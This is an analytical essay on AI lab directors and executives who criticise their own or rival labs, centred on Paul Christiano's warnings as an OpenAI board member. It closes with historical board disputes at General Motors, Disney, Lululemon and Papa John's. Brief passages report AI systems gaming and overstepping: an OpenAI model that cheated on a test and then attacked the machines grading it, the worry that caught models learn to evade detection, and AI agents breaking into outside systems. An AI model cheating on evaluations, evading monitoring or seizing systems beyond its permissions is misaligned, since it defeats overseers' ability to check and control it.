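Christiano's case for a pause rests on security. A lab that slows down for safety gains little if an adversary can steal its models or methods and carry on without it. Because others might steal any improvement a poorly protected lab makes to its algorithms, each one makes a later slowdown harder. Christiano therefore wanted labs to fix their security before making further advances in pre-training and reinforcement learning, the two main stages of training a model. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now." He thought the security fixes would take at least months, and possibly six to twelve.

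As evidence, he said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. He said they had reached Slack, the workplace messaging service, or OpenAI's shared code, and had enough access to take most of the companies' algorithmic work. If that is right, a capable intelligence service could presumably do at least as well, and his worry about theft is hard to dismiss. A pause is less clearly the answer, because labs that stop would lose ground to any competitor that carries on. Christiano admitted that few people share his view.

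He gave another interview later that month, to the television journalist Anderson Cooper. *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim* (Hopkins, 2026) describes it in the style of a detective story, so the details are more reliable than the wording. Christiano discussed an incident in July in which an OpenAI model cheated on a test and then mounted a cyberattack to seize the machines that were grading it. He worried that a system caught cheating might learn to avoid getting caught rather than stop cheating. He also said that outsiders can learn very little about what the companies are building, how secure they are, or what would prevent an accident.

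Over ten weeks, Christiano's public remarks moved from a general judgment of the industry to specific failings that he attributed to OpenAI, though usually to Anthropic as well.

### Did his estimate rise?

The 10% risk estimate that several headlines attributed to him is hard to compare with his 4% estimate from September, despite the apparent sharp rise, because the two figures refer to different events and rest on different assumptions.

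| Occasion | Event | Period | Assumption | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Statement, 9 September | Irreversible loss of control | One year | All things considered | 4% |
| Statement, 9 September | Irreversible loss of control | Three years | All things considered | 15% |
| Podcast, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | None stated | "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" |
| Podcast, 16 November | AI takeover | One year | Full speed, without precautions that slow labs much | Significantly more than 10% |
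| Press report, 16 November | AI takeover | None in the quotation | Labs build AI as fast as they can | "something like a coin flip" |
| Press report, 16 November | Death, enslavement or other disruption of normal life | One year | "Overall" | "maybe 20 percent" |

The podcast interview does not establish that Christiano's estimate more than doubled. His phrase "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" describes an order of magnitude, and his September figure of 4% already fit it, because 4% is four times 1% while 10% is only two and a half times 4%. He could have said the same thing in September. He may still have become more worried. On the podcast he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

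Wilkins (2026) reported the last two estimates in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*, taking at least some of the quotations from another outlet. The 20% covers collateral damage as well as takeover, so it should be higher than the podcast figure. Wilkins applied the coin-flip estimate to the next year or so. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) gave what is probably the same estimate, but as the risk over three years if labs fail to take proactive steps. The longer period is more plausible, because Christiano told Patel only that the risk for a single year at full speed was well above 10%.

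### Can a safety committee member speak as a private citizen?

Patel introduced Christiano as "speaking as a private citizen". According to Constantin, Christiano stressed this himself and said he was not reporting the board's views. Hopkins writes that he was similarly careful with Cooper, speaking as a researcher and a citizen.

Christiano is one of eleven directors, and without the disclaimer some listeners might have taken his call for a pause as news of what the Foundation was about to order. He also kept to the disclaimer when he told Patel that a pause would be reasonably likely if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on one, as he did not say where anyone stood.

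The subject of his remarks is much harder to separate from his work on the board, because his committee oversees the practices he was criticising. If he says on a podcast that OpenAI's security is too weak for its research to continue safely, he presumably still believes it when the committee meets, so OpenAI's managers can learn from his interviews what he is likely to press for in private. It is unclear whether the committee could order the pause he wants. Its best-documented power is to halt a release, but the work on algorithms happens inside the company long before there is anything to release.

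Listeners also cannot tell where Christiano's facts come from. His remarks about intruders had some public basis, since Patel mentioned outside researchers who had used Anthropic's Claude to reach OpenAI's internal code. Christiano may have relied entirely on public reports and his own judgement, but as a member of the safety committee he is unusually well placed to know how much an intruder could have taken. His audience therefore has reason to give his claim more weight than an ordinary researcher's, even when he calls himself a private citizen.

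Christiano's board seat may also affect his language. He posted notes on public communication in the LessWrong discussion, and readers took them to mean that he had softened his tone because he was now a director. One suggested that people should allow for this and imagine what he would otherwise have written. Another found the statement stark compared with his earlier writing, perhaps because the danger now seemed closer.

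So the disclaimer means that he was not committing the board to anything, but it does little to separate what he says from what he knows and decides as a director.

### How the headlines treated him

Patel's own headline named Christiano but not OpenAI. The headlines on the articles by Gibbs, Wilkins and Constantin called him an "OpenAI board member" without naming him. Editors had reason to do this, since few readers would recognise his name and his board seat is a large part of what makes the remarks newsworthy. Constantin's article put the private-citizen disclaimer directly under the headline. Gibbs and Wilkins did not mention it, though they were covering the lecture rather than the podcast.

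Some outlets also left out important details when they shortened what he said. Christiano gave no date when he told the Toronto audience how they would probably die, but Wilkins wrote that AI accidents would become the most likely cause of death "in a matter of months". In September, AInauten News' *OpenAI not on track to reduce risk of ‘catastrophic’ loss of control* (2026), a summary of another outlet's story, had a headline that attributed this judgement to a board member and left out the rest of the industry. The headline was accurate in that he had included OpenAI, but it presented a criticism of every lab as a criticism of one, which he had specifically tried to avoid.

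A TechCrunch report on Christiano's appointment, reprinted by Ammon News, called him "a prominent AI doomer", a mildly mocking term for people who expect AI to end in disaster. The headline of a Ukrainian version, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), described him as a well-known fighter against artificial intelligence, which is odd because he helped invent one of the main methods for training it.

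Wilkins also asked why Christiano isn't doing everything he can to shut OpenAI down if he really believes its products could wipe out humanity. In his September statement, Christiano said he expects to reduce the risk more by working on OpenAI's safety oversight, which partly answers the question. His approach depends on the committee having real influence, and little of its work is public.

### OpenAI's response

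OpenAI knew Christiano was a critic when it appointed him. In its announcement, the OpenAI Foundation called him "an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate" and said its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions". Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, praised Christiano's work as rigorous and said he would strengthen the board's oversight.

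All of this came before the November remarks. OpenAI, Altman, Taylor and Kolter do not appear to have replied publicly to those remarks, and the articles by Gibbs and Wilkins include no comment from the company. Сизов reports that Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, had also made no public comment on the summer's safety incidents, and that OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked what he thought of the company's approach to safety after them.

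In 2023, by contrast, Toner's paper led Altman to complain and prompted talk of removing her within weeks, although her criticism was much milder than Christiano's. She had questioned a past product launch. Christiano said in widely reported interviews that AI might soon escape human control and that labs, including his own, should immediately stop part of their research.

Different circumstances could explain some of this. Toner compared OpenAI unfavourably with Anthropic, whereas Christiano usually criticises the two together, so his remarks give customers and recruits less reason to prefer Anthropic. In 2023 executives also stood to gain a majority of the board by removing Toner, but Altman now has only one vote out of eleven. OpenAI would also have a legal problem if Christiano left, because he is one of the two Foundation-only directors it must have.

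OpenAI has not commented publicly on Christiano's remarks, so it is unclear what it thinks of them or whether anyone has complained to him. Altman's complaint about Toner was private until the New York Times saw his email, and a similar email about Christiano could exist.

The company was much less reserved about three former safety researchers, who said in October 2026 that it had fired them for warning about the dangers of AI. CNA's *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported that OpenAI denied this and said an internal investigation had found a serious breach. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reported the researchers' argument that their dismissal would make other safety staff afraid to raise concerns. Because the reasons for the dismissals are disputed, the dismissals are weak evidence that OpenAI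 punishes criticism. But its tolerance of Christiano is little reassurance to employees, because OpenAI's managers can fire a researcher but not a director of the Foundation.

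## What happens when a lab's directors criticise rival labs?

Paul Christiano usually criticises OpenAI and Anthropic together. The chief executives of AI labs, most of whom sit on their own boards, are more likely to single out a competitor. They risk much less than Toner did, because the rival's owners cannot remove them and they owe those owners no fiduciary duty. They also have none of the rival board's confidential papers to leak, and nobody can ask why they didn't fix the problem themselves. They do risk a defamation suit, criticism in return, or trouble with customers and officials who dislike the quarrel.

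Criticism of a rival lab is weak evidence when it carries little risk for the speaker, who might have made it whether or not it was true. To use invented figures, suppose a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that a lab has a serious safety fault. A rival's chief executive, who gains either way, would criticise the lab 80% of the time if the fault existed and 60% of the time if it did not, so the criticism should raise the reader's estimate only to about 36%. A director of the lab itself would speak up far less often, say 20% of the time if there was a fault and 2% if there was none, so her criticism should raise the estimate from 30% to about 81%.

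A director's motive for criticising a rival lab matters much less when the criticism is a specific claim that others can check than when readers have to take the director's word for it.

### Altman on the eve of Anthropic's share offering

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, Sam Altman appeared with Greg Brockman at the New York Times' DealBook Summit. Asked about Anthropic's safety practices, Altman replied, "I don't know, and I think they also don't really know what we're doing." *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reports that he also said a "race dynamic in the fog of war" was bad and that the moment called for more caution.

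Altman's remark was mild, since he didn't accuse Anthropic of anything and said its people knew just as little about OpenAI. But the headline included only the part about Anthropic, and an investor who read no further would have taken it as a warning.

Altman's ignorance was at least partly real. The two labs hide their plans from each other, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) reports that executives at both had pressed their bankers for news of the other's share offering. Some banks put up internal barriers between the teams to stop leaks. This secrecy can lead a lab to rush. According to the same report, OpenAI heard in late 2022 that Anthropic was working on a chatbot, and Altman immediately told employees to fast-track a competing product. Two weeks later OpenAI released ChatGPT, the launch that, according to Toner's paper, made other companies cut corners.

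Altman could have made a more specific criticism of Anthropic, which had disclosed that summer that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. That criticism would have been checkable but awkward for him to make. OpenAI's own agents had broken into Hugging Face and government systems, and in the same session he described those incidents as lessons learned, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times' report.

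OpenAI stood to gain from doubts about Anthropic because the two compete for the same investors. Each had hoped that listing first would help it shape how the market valued them both. *OpenAI bosses shrug off Anthropic's IPO* (Dina, 2026) reported that Altman and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, shrugged off losing the race to list first. Altman said at the summit that OpenAI still planned to go public at some point. He owns no shares in OpenAI, so he had no direct financial stake in the answer, but Brockman, who was sitting beside him, had a stake in the company worth at least $30 billion.

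Altman's remark had no visible effect on the offering. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion, and a private placement raised another $26 billion, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The shares closed their first day up 17%, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). They might have risen further without the remark, but nothing suggests that buyers paid it much attention. Before ringing the opening bell, Dario Amodei said that "an obsession with safety" was part of Anthropic's DNA. He was advertising too, but he had to be more careful than Altman because the rules on statements around a share offering mainly bind the company selling the shares.

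### Amodei's leaked memo

Amodei did not intend his harshest criticism of OpenAI to be public. Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, collapsed on 27 February 2026 after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it would designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

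Within hours Amodei sent a memo to more than 2,000 employees. He called Altman's public statements "straight up lies" and OpenAI's staff "sort of a gullible bunch". The news site The Information published the memo on 4 March. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* sets out the memo's main claims, some of which are much easier to check than others.

| Claim in the memo | How it stands |
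| --- | --- |
| OpenAI let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes" | Correct: OpenAI published the clause the next day |
| Human control of weapons rests on a Pentagon policy that the secretary can change | Mostly correct, though OpenAI disputes that a change would matter |
| OpenAI's technical safeguards are "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" | An expert's guess, with no measurement behind it |
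| The contractor Palantir offered both labs a filter that would placate unhappy staff | Little to do with OpenAI, which, a person familiar with its plans said, was not using Palantir for defence work |
| The administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump, as Brockman had | Brockman and his wife reportedly gave $25 million; the administration's motives are unproven |
| Altman was trying to make it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic | Unproven, and OpenAI publicly opposed the designation |

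The dispute over weapons policy depends on the wording of the contract. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) argues that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen the limits. The published extract only partly supports this. It names a dated directive for testing autonomous systems, but the sentence on human control refers simply to whatever "Department policy" requires. OpenAI also argued that its models would run only in the cloud and so could not power fully autonomous weapons.

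Amodei knew more about this subject than almost any other critic, because he had just negotiated with the Pentagon himself. He wrote that near the end of the talks, the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He took this as a sign that the Pentagon wanted to analyse data bought from commercial brokers.

OpenAI's original contract ruled out "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information but did not mention purchased data, which was much the same gap that had worried Anthropic. OpenAI tried to close it within three days, adding a ban on deliberate surveillance on 2 March that expressly covers "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information".

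The memo leaked two days after the amendment, so the leak cannot have caused it. Fortune (2026) reported on 2 March that many AI researchers and policy experts had criticised the deal, and OpenAI employees had objected too. Altman conceded that it "looked opportunistic and sloppy". Some lawyers still doubted the new wording, because a ban on "deliberate" tracking may allow the government to collect the same information incidentally. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had only raised more questions.

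On 5 March, in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei apologised for the tone of the memo, which he said did not reflect his "careful or considered views" and was by then out of date. He withdrew none of its specific claims about OpenAI's contract, and did not address Altman or OpenAI's staff. Altman's only reply that day seems to have been indirect. *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he said it was "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power.

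Nolan also describes a backlash among people who had sympathised with Anthropic. They pointed out that many of the OpenAI employees whom Amodei had called gullible had signed open letters supporting his position.

Calling a competitor a liar lost Amodei some goodwill, but the memo's remarks about Trump were a greater danger to Anthropic. Amodei had written that Anthropic, unlike Altman, had not given the president "dictator-style praise". Peers, in *Anthropic CEO's Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*, thought the memo could wreck any settlement with the Pentagon, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026) treated the apology as directed at the administration. The Pentagon confirmed the designation on the day the memo leaked, but it had announced its decision the previous week, so the leak was not the cause.

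### Musk on OpenAI

Elon Musk has criticised OpenAI for years, first as a disappointed founder and then as a competitor. He co-chaired its board with Sam Altman until he left in February 2018. In February 2023 he complained on Twitter that it had become "a closed source, maximum-profit company effectively controlled by Microsoft". The next month he set up his own lab, xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX. He also signed an open letter asking all labs to pause training on anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no major lab did. GPT-4 was OpenAI's model, so a pause would have held back the leading lab while Musk was still hiring.

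Musk's inside knowledge of OpenAI was five years old by then, but anyone could check the charges in his post. He was right that OpenAI had become closed, since it no longer released its best models for others to download and inspect. "Maximum-profit" was an exaggeration, because OpenAI capped its investors' returns at the time. His claim that Microsoft controlled OpenAI was wrong in the legal sense but closer to the truth about bargaining power. When the directors dismissed Altman that November, Microsoft had no say in the vote, but its offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave credible.

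Musk's failed lawsuit against OpenAI may have added to the pressure on the company in May 2025, when it dropped a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. OpenAI credited civic leaders and its talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, not Musk. The attorneys general had the power to block the plan.

The suit benefited the public more clearly through the evidence it produced. Zico Kolter's sworn testimony about his committee's requests for delays came out because Musk, a competitor, had taken the company to court. Musk's motives do not make that testimony less informative.

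### Reid Hoffman, an outside director

Reid Hoffman, who left OpenAI's board in 2023, also sat on Microsoft's board for about a decade as a non-executive director. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that suited it. Hoffman defended the company on X as "one of the good guys". He wrote that Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI were trying to deploy AI safely, while some other labs were "making decisions that clearly disregard safety and societal impact", and gave "bots that sometimes go full-fascist" as an example.

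Hoffman named no one, but he presumably meant Grok, xAI's chatbot, which had praised Hitler in public posts that July. The posts were easy to verify, and xAI had already apologised for them. Hoffman disclosed that his venture capital firm, Greylock, had invested in Anthropic (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Sacks replied by calling Hoffman a funder of "dirty tricks" against Trump, and Musk endorsed Sacks. In these replies, neither man addressed what Hoffman had said about safety.

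Hoffman was blunter in June 2026, within two weeks of SpaceX's share offering. On a podcast he called xAI "a complete train wreck", a description he attributed to Musk, and argued that SpaceX was trying to buy its way "into relevance". He also said that all of xAI's founders had left, which was nearly right, as all 11 of Musk's co-founders had gone by May, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’*. He was criticising xAI as a business, and his comments had little to do with safety.

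Hoffman's seat on Microsoft's board gave him no inside information about xAI, so he was relying on public facts and his experience as an investor. He had plenty to gain because he had invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. He also had little to lose, since he had already decided not to stand again for Microsoft's board. Bishop (2026), in *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board*, reported that Hoffman would leave in December. His investments gave him much the same interest in the outcome as a chief executive would have, although an outside director can sound more detached.

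### What competitors are well placed to notice

A competitor is often the outsider best able to find a fault in a lab's work. Its researchers build the same kind of system and know where it tends to fail. It also has a reason to look for faults, which a journalist or an overstretched regulator may lack. Amodei knew which words to look for in OpenAI's contract because the Pentagon had just asked him to delete them from his own. If everyone dismissed such warnings as self-interested, some real faults would stay hidden for longer.

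The clearest case of a regulator acting involved Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive and a member of its board. Amazon develops its own models but is also a large investor in Anthropic. In June 2026 Jassy warned about a jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 model, apparently to officials and not in public. On 11 June the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to Fable and another model, Mythos, and Anthropic had to take both off the market. Lichtenberg, citing Fortune's reporting, describes Jassy's warning as the trigger.

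The fault was real, and Anthropic was already working on it. Jassy's warning was also more credible than most criticism of a rival, because Amazon had invested in Anthropic and could lose money if it suffered. Even so, many cybersecurity experts thought the order was disproportionate. Hoffman called the government's approach "autocratic willy-nilly" and was most troubled that it had penalised Anthropic but not OpenAI, though he had money in both.

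## How have other companies dealt with directors who criticised them in public?

Helen Toner lost her seat on OpenAI's board within weeks of criticising the company, while Paul Christiano still has his. Two cases at one lab are too few to generalise from. Disputes at four older companies are better documented, and each lasted long enough to show what happened to the critic and the complaint. The critics were Ross Perot at General Motors, Roy Disney and Stanley Gold at Disney, Chip Wilson at Lululemon and John Schnatter at Papa John's. All five left their boards, and only Roy Disney and Gold clearly got much of what they had asked for, after resigning.

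### Ross Perot at General Motors

General Motors bought Electronic Data Systems (EDS), Ross Perot's computer services company, in 1984. Perot took part of the price in a special class of GM stock, which made him GM's largest shareholder, with only 0.8% of its shares. He joined GM's board and remained chairman of EDS.

Ross Perot first complained in private. In October 1985 he sent Roger Smith, GM's chairman, a five-page letter that criticised his autocratic management and told him to "stop treating me as a problem" (Financial History, 2016). That December he cast the board's only vote against buying Hughes Aircraft. He was also in dispute with GM over what EDS could charge and over contracts he thought GM had promised, so GM could reasonably see him as a supplier with a grievance as well as a director.

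In the summer of 1986, Perot told the Wall Street Journal that GM had to "nuke the old GM system" and could not become competitive just by spending money on technology. He also proposed that GM abolish its executive parking and dining rooms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *GM Buys Perot Out for $750M; He Calls It ‘Morally Wrong’*.

GM tried and failed to sell EDS to AT&T, then bought Perot out. *Grobow v. Perot* (Jacobs, 1987), a Delaware court decision, summarises the deal as described in the complaints of shareholders who sued over it. The board approved the purchase on 1 December 1986 without inviting Perot to the meeting. GM paid $742.8 million, of which about $693 million went to Perot and the rest to his colleagues at EDS. Perot resigned and promised not to criticise GM's management, agreeing to pay up to $7.5 million in damages if he did.

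Perot and GM disagreed about who had wanted the buyout. According to the complaints, Perot demanded in June that GM either let him run EDS as he saw fit or buy him out, and later added terms so generous that he thought no board would accept them. Perot said in the Los Angeles Times' *Perot Says He Fought GM Officer Bonuses* that his letter had listed a buyout as the last of four options and advised against it. He put the money in escrow for two weeks so that GM could change its mind, but GM didn't. GM's general counsel said Perot had shown no concern about the price until he had the money.

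Perot was criticising GM again within a week. At a press conference in Detroit, he said the company had spent nearly $40 billion over a few years and lost market share, and had just thrown "$700 million at a guy that didn't want it". The maximum penalty was about 1% of what he had received, so it was unlikely to deter him much. Smith then introduced him for a speech, in which he was more restrained and did not attack GM by name.

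The buyout won Perot allies he had lacked as a director. The Council of Institutional Investors, whose members controlled $175 billion in public pension money, demanded an explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Investor Group Sides With Ousted Board Member* reported that the council's co-chairman, Harrison Goldin, asked why GM had got rid of its "most able board member". GM's executives said they had paid a premium of only $1.50 a share, but published accounts put the price at $56.50 a share when the stock was trading at $31.375. Both figures could be correct, because GM had priced the shares at $33 and most of the rest was apparently for notes Perot had held since the merger.

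GM gave these investors a large share buyback, announced in March 1987, though Perot had asked for something else. Analysts traced the buyback to Smith's meetings with angry institutions, according to the Los Angeles Times (1987). Jacobs dismissed the shareholders' suits in February 1987, and Delaware's supreme court upheld the ruling the following year. The courts based their decisions on whether the shareholders should first have asked GM's board to act, so they did not endorse the deal as wise.

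Smith kept his job, and his spending went ahead. Financial History later judged that GM had wasted much of the $80 billion it put into plants and equipment under Smith, as well as the money it paid Perot. That judgment benefits from hindsight, but it suggests Perot was largely right about GM and had little influence on it.

### Roy Disney and Stanley Gold at Disney

Roy Disney, Walt Disney's nephew, was vice chairman of the Walt Disney Company and ran its animation division. He and Gold, his longtime associate on the board, had helped bring in Michael Eisner as chief executive in 1984, but by 2003 they wanted him removed.

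Stanley Gold's criticism of Disney also began inside the boardroom. From August 2002 he wrote to his fellow directors about missed forecasts and executive bonuses. According to Gold (2003), in *Stanley Gold's Resignation Letter*, the board criticised him for putting such questions in writing. It also ruled that he was not independent, at first because his daughter worked for Disney and later because of his ties to Roy Disney, and he lost his places on two important committees as a result. A new policy then barred directors from communicating with shareholders and the media. This is Gold's own account, but he addressed it to people who had been in the room.

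In November 2003 the board's governance committee left Roy Disney off the list of candidates for the next election. He was 73, and the company's new rules required directors to retire at 72. Next TV's *Roy Disney Resigns, Rips Eisner* reported that the committee also dropped two longtime supporters of Eisner, aged 76 and 77. Gold called the age limit a pretext. He wrote that the limit exempted managers, that the board classed Roy Disney as one, and that the other two directors had asked to leave.

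Roy Disney resigned on 30 November. His letter to Eisner, reproduced by Animated Views (2003), listed seven failures, including the ABC network's poor ratings, theme parks built "on the cheap", the loss of creative staff, bad relations with partners such as Pixar, and the lack of a plan for Eisner's succession. Gold resigned the next day, writing that he might achieve more from outside the boardroom. Both asked Disney to file their letters with the US securities regulator. This kind of disclosure caused trouble for Hewlett-Packard after a director resigned in 2006.

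The two men set up a website, SaveDisney, and asked shareholders to withhold their votes from Eisner and three other directors. They nominated no candidates. Eisner was running unopposed and would keep his seat regardless, so withholding a vote was only a protest. *Disney Board Hits Back at Dissidents* reported that Disney's directors accused the two men of a "misleading and distorted campaign" and of putting their own interests first.

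Gold and Roy Disney found influential supporters. Institutional Shareholder Services, a firm that advises large investors on how to vote, recommended withholding support from Eisner, and California's public employees' pension fund refused to vote for him. Shortly before the meeting, Pixar ended its partnership with the Walt Disney Company, which bore out one of the seven complaints, and the cable company Comcast made an unsolicited takeover bid. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney’s Eisner Loses Top Post, Stays as CEO*, both events added momentum to the campaign.

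On 3 March 2004 shareholders withheld 43% of the votes cast on Eisner, about 772 million against 1,008 million in favour, according to Next TV's *43% of Disney Voters Don’t Endorse Eisner*. The final figure was 45%. That evening the board replaced Eisner as chairman with George Mitchell, a former senator, although shareholders had withheld nearly a quarter of the votes from Mitchell too. Eisner remained chief executive. The Walt Disney Company (2004) interpreted the vote largely as a message about governance but conceded that some shareholders wanted new management.

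Six months later, Eisner told the board by letter that he would retire in September 2006 (Eisner, 2004, *Text of Eisner's Letter*). His deputy, Robert Iger, succeeded him a year earlier than that.

The campaign had weakened by the 2005 meeting, where all 12 directors won at least 92% of the vote even though Gold and Roy Disney opposed every one of them (CFO, 2005). The two men sued in May, alleging that the search that led to Iger's appointment was a sham, and dropped the case in July. In return, Roy Disney received a consulting contract, an office and the title of director emeritus, which gave him no vote and no right to attend meetings. Iger had already dismantled Eisner's strategic planning department and begun to repair relations with Pixar (Los Angeles Times, *Feud at Disney Ends Quietly*, 2005). Gold and Roy Disney did not get the successor they wanted, but Eisner left and the company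 changed several things they had complained about.

### Chip Wilson at Lululemon

Wilson founded the yoga clothing company Lululemon in 1998. In 2013 the company recalled some trousers because they were see-through, and Wilson made matters worse by blaming the size of women's thighs. He stepped down as chairman that December but remained a director with about 27% of the shares.

On 11 June 2014, the day of lululemon's annual meeting, its founder, Chip Wilson, announced that he had voted against re-electing two fellow directors, RoAnn Costin and the new chairman, Michael Casey. In his statement, *lululemon Founder Chip Wilson Votes Against Re-Election of Outside Directors* (PR Newswire, 2014), he complained that the board favoured short-term results over product, culture and brand. Because he issued it that day, other shareholders had almost no time to vote with him.

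Hardly any other lululemon shareholders joined Wilson in opposing Casey and Costin. The company's *Form 8-K* (2014) records 39.5 million votes withheld from Casey and 39.6 million from Costin, against 79.7 million in favour of each. Wilson owned 40.2 million shares, so his votes alone could account for all the votes withheld from either director. Laurent Potdevin, the new chief executive, whom Wilson had not opposed, had fewer than half a million votes withheld.

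Wilson was still the largest shareholder, and Lululemon had good reason to settle. In August he sold half his stake for $845 million to Advent, a private equity firm that had invested in Lululemon before. Advent received two board seats, one as co-chairman, and Lululemon agreed to let an outside expert review the board's procedures. Wilson and Advent accepted limits on what they could do at the next two annual meetings. Wilson welcomed the new directors, but Advent was not simply his ally. It had also worked with five of the board's ten members, according to Shop-Eat-Surf-Outdoor's *Lululemon, company founder, and private equity firm reach stock sale agreement* (2014). Casey stayed on as the other co-chairman.

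Wilson left the board in February 2015, saying he had needed "a strong voice to make myself heard" and that Lululemon was now "back on track" (Kell, 2015). By June 2016 he was criticising the company again, this time for losing ground to Nike and Under Armour (Fortune, 2016).

Wilson's most successful campaign came a decade later, when he was no longer a director and owned less than 9% of the company. He attacked its management from December 2025 and put forward three candidates for the board. *Lululemon Speaks Out Against Its Founder* (Small, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company called him "misguided" and his ideas "outdated". It settled with him the same month. Under the agreement (lululemon, 2026), two of his candidates joined the board and the company promised to add another director with experience in clothing. Wilson accepted a non-disparagement clause for about 18 months.

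Wilson had gained two board seats with roughly a third of his former stake, but Lululemon had become a much weaker company. Its shares had halved in a year, and the activist investor Elliott had built a $1 billion stake and was demanding its own changes, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lululemon shareholders back board slate after truce with founder* (2026). Lululemon had also chosen a new chief executive before the settlement, so Wilson deserves only part of the credit for the change in direction.

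### John Schnatter at Papa John's

Schnatter's case differs from the others because his own conduct started the dispute. In late 2017 he stepped down as chief executive of Papa John's, the pizza chain he had founded, after blaming weak sales on protests by American football players. He resigned as chairman in July 2018 after it emerged that he had used a racial slur on a conference call. He admitted it and apologised, but said the reports had taken his words out of context. He remained a director and owned about 30% of the shares.

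Within days he called his resignation a mistake. In a letter to the board obtained by Restaurant Business, he complained that the directors had asked him to go, apparently without investigating.

Later in July the board adopted a "poison pill", a plan that makes it ruinously expensive for any shareholder to exceed a set stake, usually by letting everyone else buy new shares cheaply. The Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that it was meant to stop Schnatter from gaining control. The limit was 15% for most shareholders and 31% for him, so he could buy barely one more percentage point. The plan also restricted communication between shareholders, which made it harder for him to gather support.

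Schnatter then took his case to shareholders and employees. He set up a website called SavePapaJohns and promoted it with a full-page ad in the Louisville newspaper, saying the company wanted to "silence" him, according to Nation's Restaurant News' *Papa John's founder heightens pressure on company*.

At the end of August, a committee of Papa John's directors published an open letter attacking the company's founder, John Schnatter. The directors accused him of repeatedly going around the board and of making unscripted remarks that had damaged the company's reputation and share price (Morris, 2018, *Papa John's Board Rips Into Papa John in New Open Letter*).

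Schnatter did better in court than with shareholders. In January 2019 a Delaware judge ruled that he was entitled to company records that Papa John's had refused to give him, according to CBS News' *The Last Slice*. But by then the hedge fund Starboard Value had invested $200 million in the company, on terms that required the fund to vote for the existing directors.

The two sides settled in March 2019. Schnatter agreed to drop two lawsuits and leave the board, either when the company appointed an independent director acceptable to both sides or at the annual meeting in April. Meat+Poultry reported that the new director could have no ties to Starboard or Schnatter. Papa John's also removed the restriction on communication between shareholders and released Starboard from its promise to support the existing board, according to CBS News' *Papa John's, John Schnatter Reach Settlement Agreement*.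 Schnatter won fairer rules for shareholders but did not get his old job back. This is weak evidence of how companies treat criticism, because Papa John's had good reason to distance itself from him whatever he said about the board.

### The silent revolt at Automattic

A recent boardroom fight at Automattic, which owns the blogging service WordPress.com and the social network Tumblr, superficially resembles these cases. On 9 September 2026, its board voted to put Matt Mullenweg, the founder and chief executive, on paid leave. He was back in charge 33 hours later, and the three directors who had tried to sideline him were gone, along with the finance chief and the chief legal officer.

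Automattic's directors never criticised Matt Mullenweg publicly. None has explained the vote against him, and Mullenweg has not said how he reversed it. *Inside the 33-hour failed boardroom coup to overthrow Wordpress founder Matt Mullenweg* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that even a person familiar with BlackRock's investment in Automattic learned of the vote from the news and could not understand how it was undone.

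Automattic is a closer match for OpenAI in November 2023, where the directors also dismissed a popular chief executive and explained very little. Neither group of directors made a public case that staff or investors could support. This clearly hurt the directors at OpenAI, but at Automattic, Mullenweg may have had legal powers that would have let him win whatever the directors said.

### Why allies mattered more than shares

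| Critic | Share of the company | Stayed on the board? | Did policy or leadership change? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perot, General Motors | 0.8% | No: bought out in 1986 | No: Smith and his strategy stayed |
| Disney and Gold, Disney | A small percentage | No: resigned in 2003 | Yes: Eisner lost the chairmanship in 2004 and the top job in 2005 |
| Wilson, Lululemon, 2013–15 | 27%, then about 14% | No: left in 2015 | Partly: two new directors and an outside review |
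| Schnatter, Papa John's | About 30% | No: agreed to leave in 2019 | Little: looser limits on shareholders |
| Wilson, Lululemon, 2026 | 8.7% | Had left in 2015 | Partly: two of his candidates joined the board |

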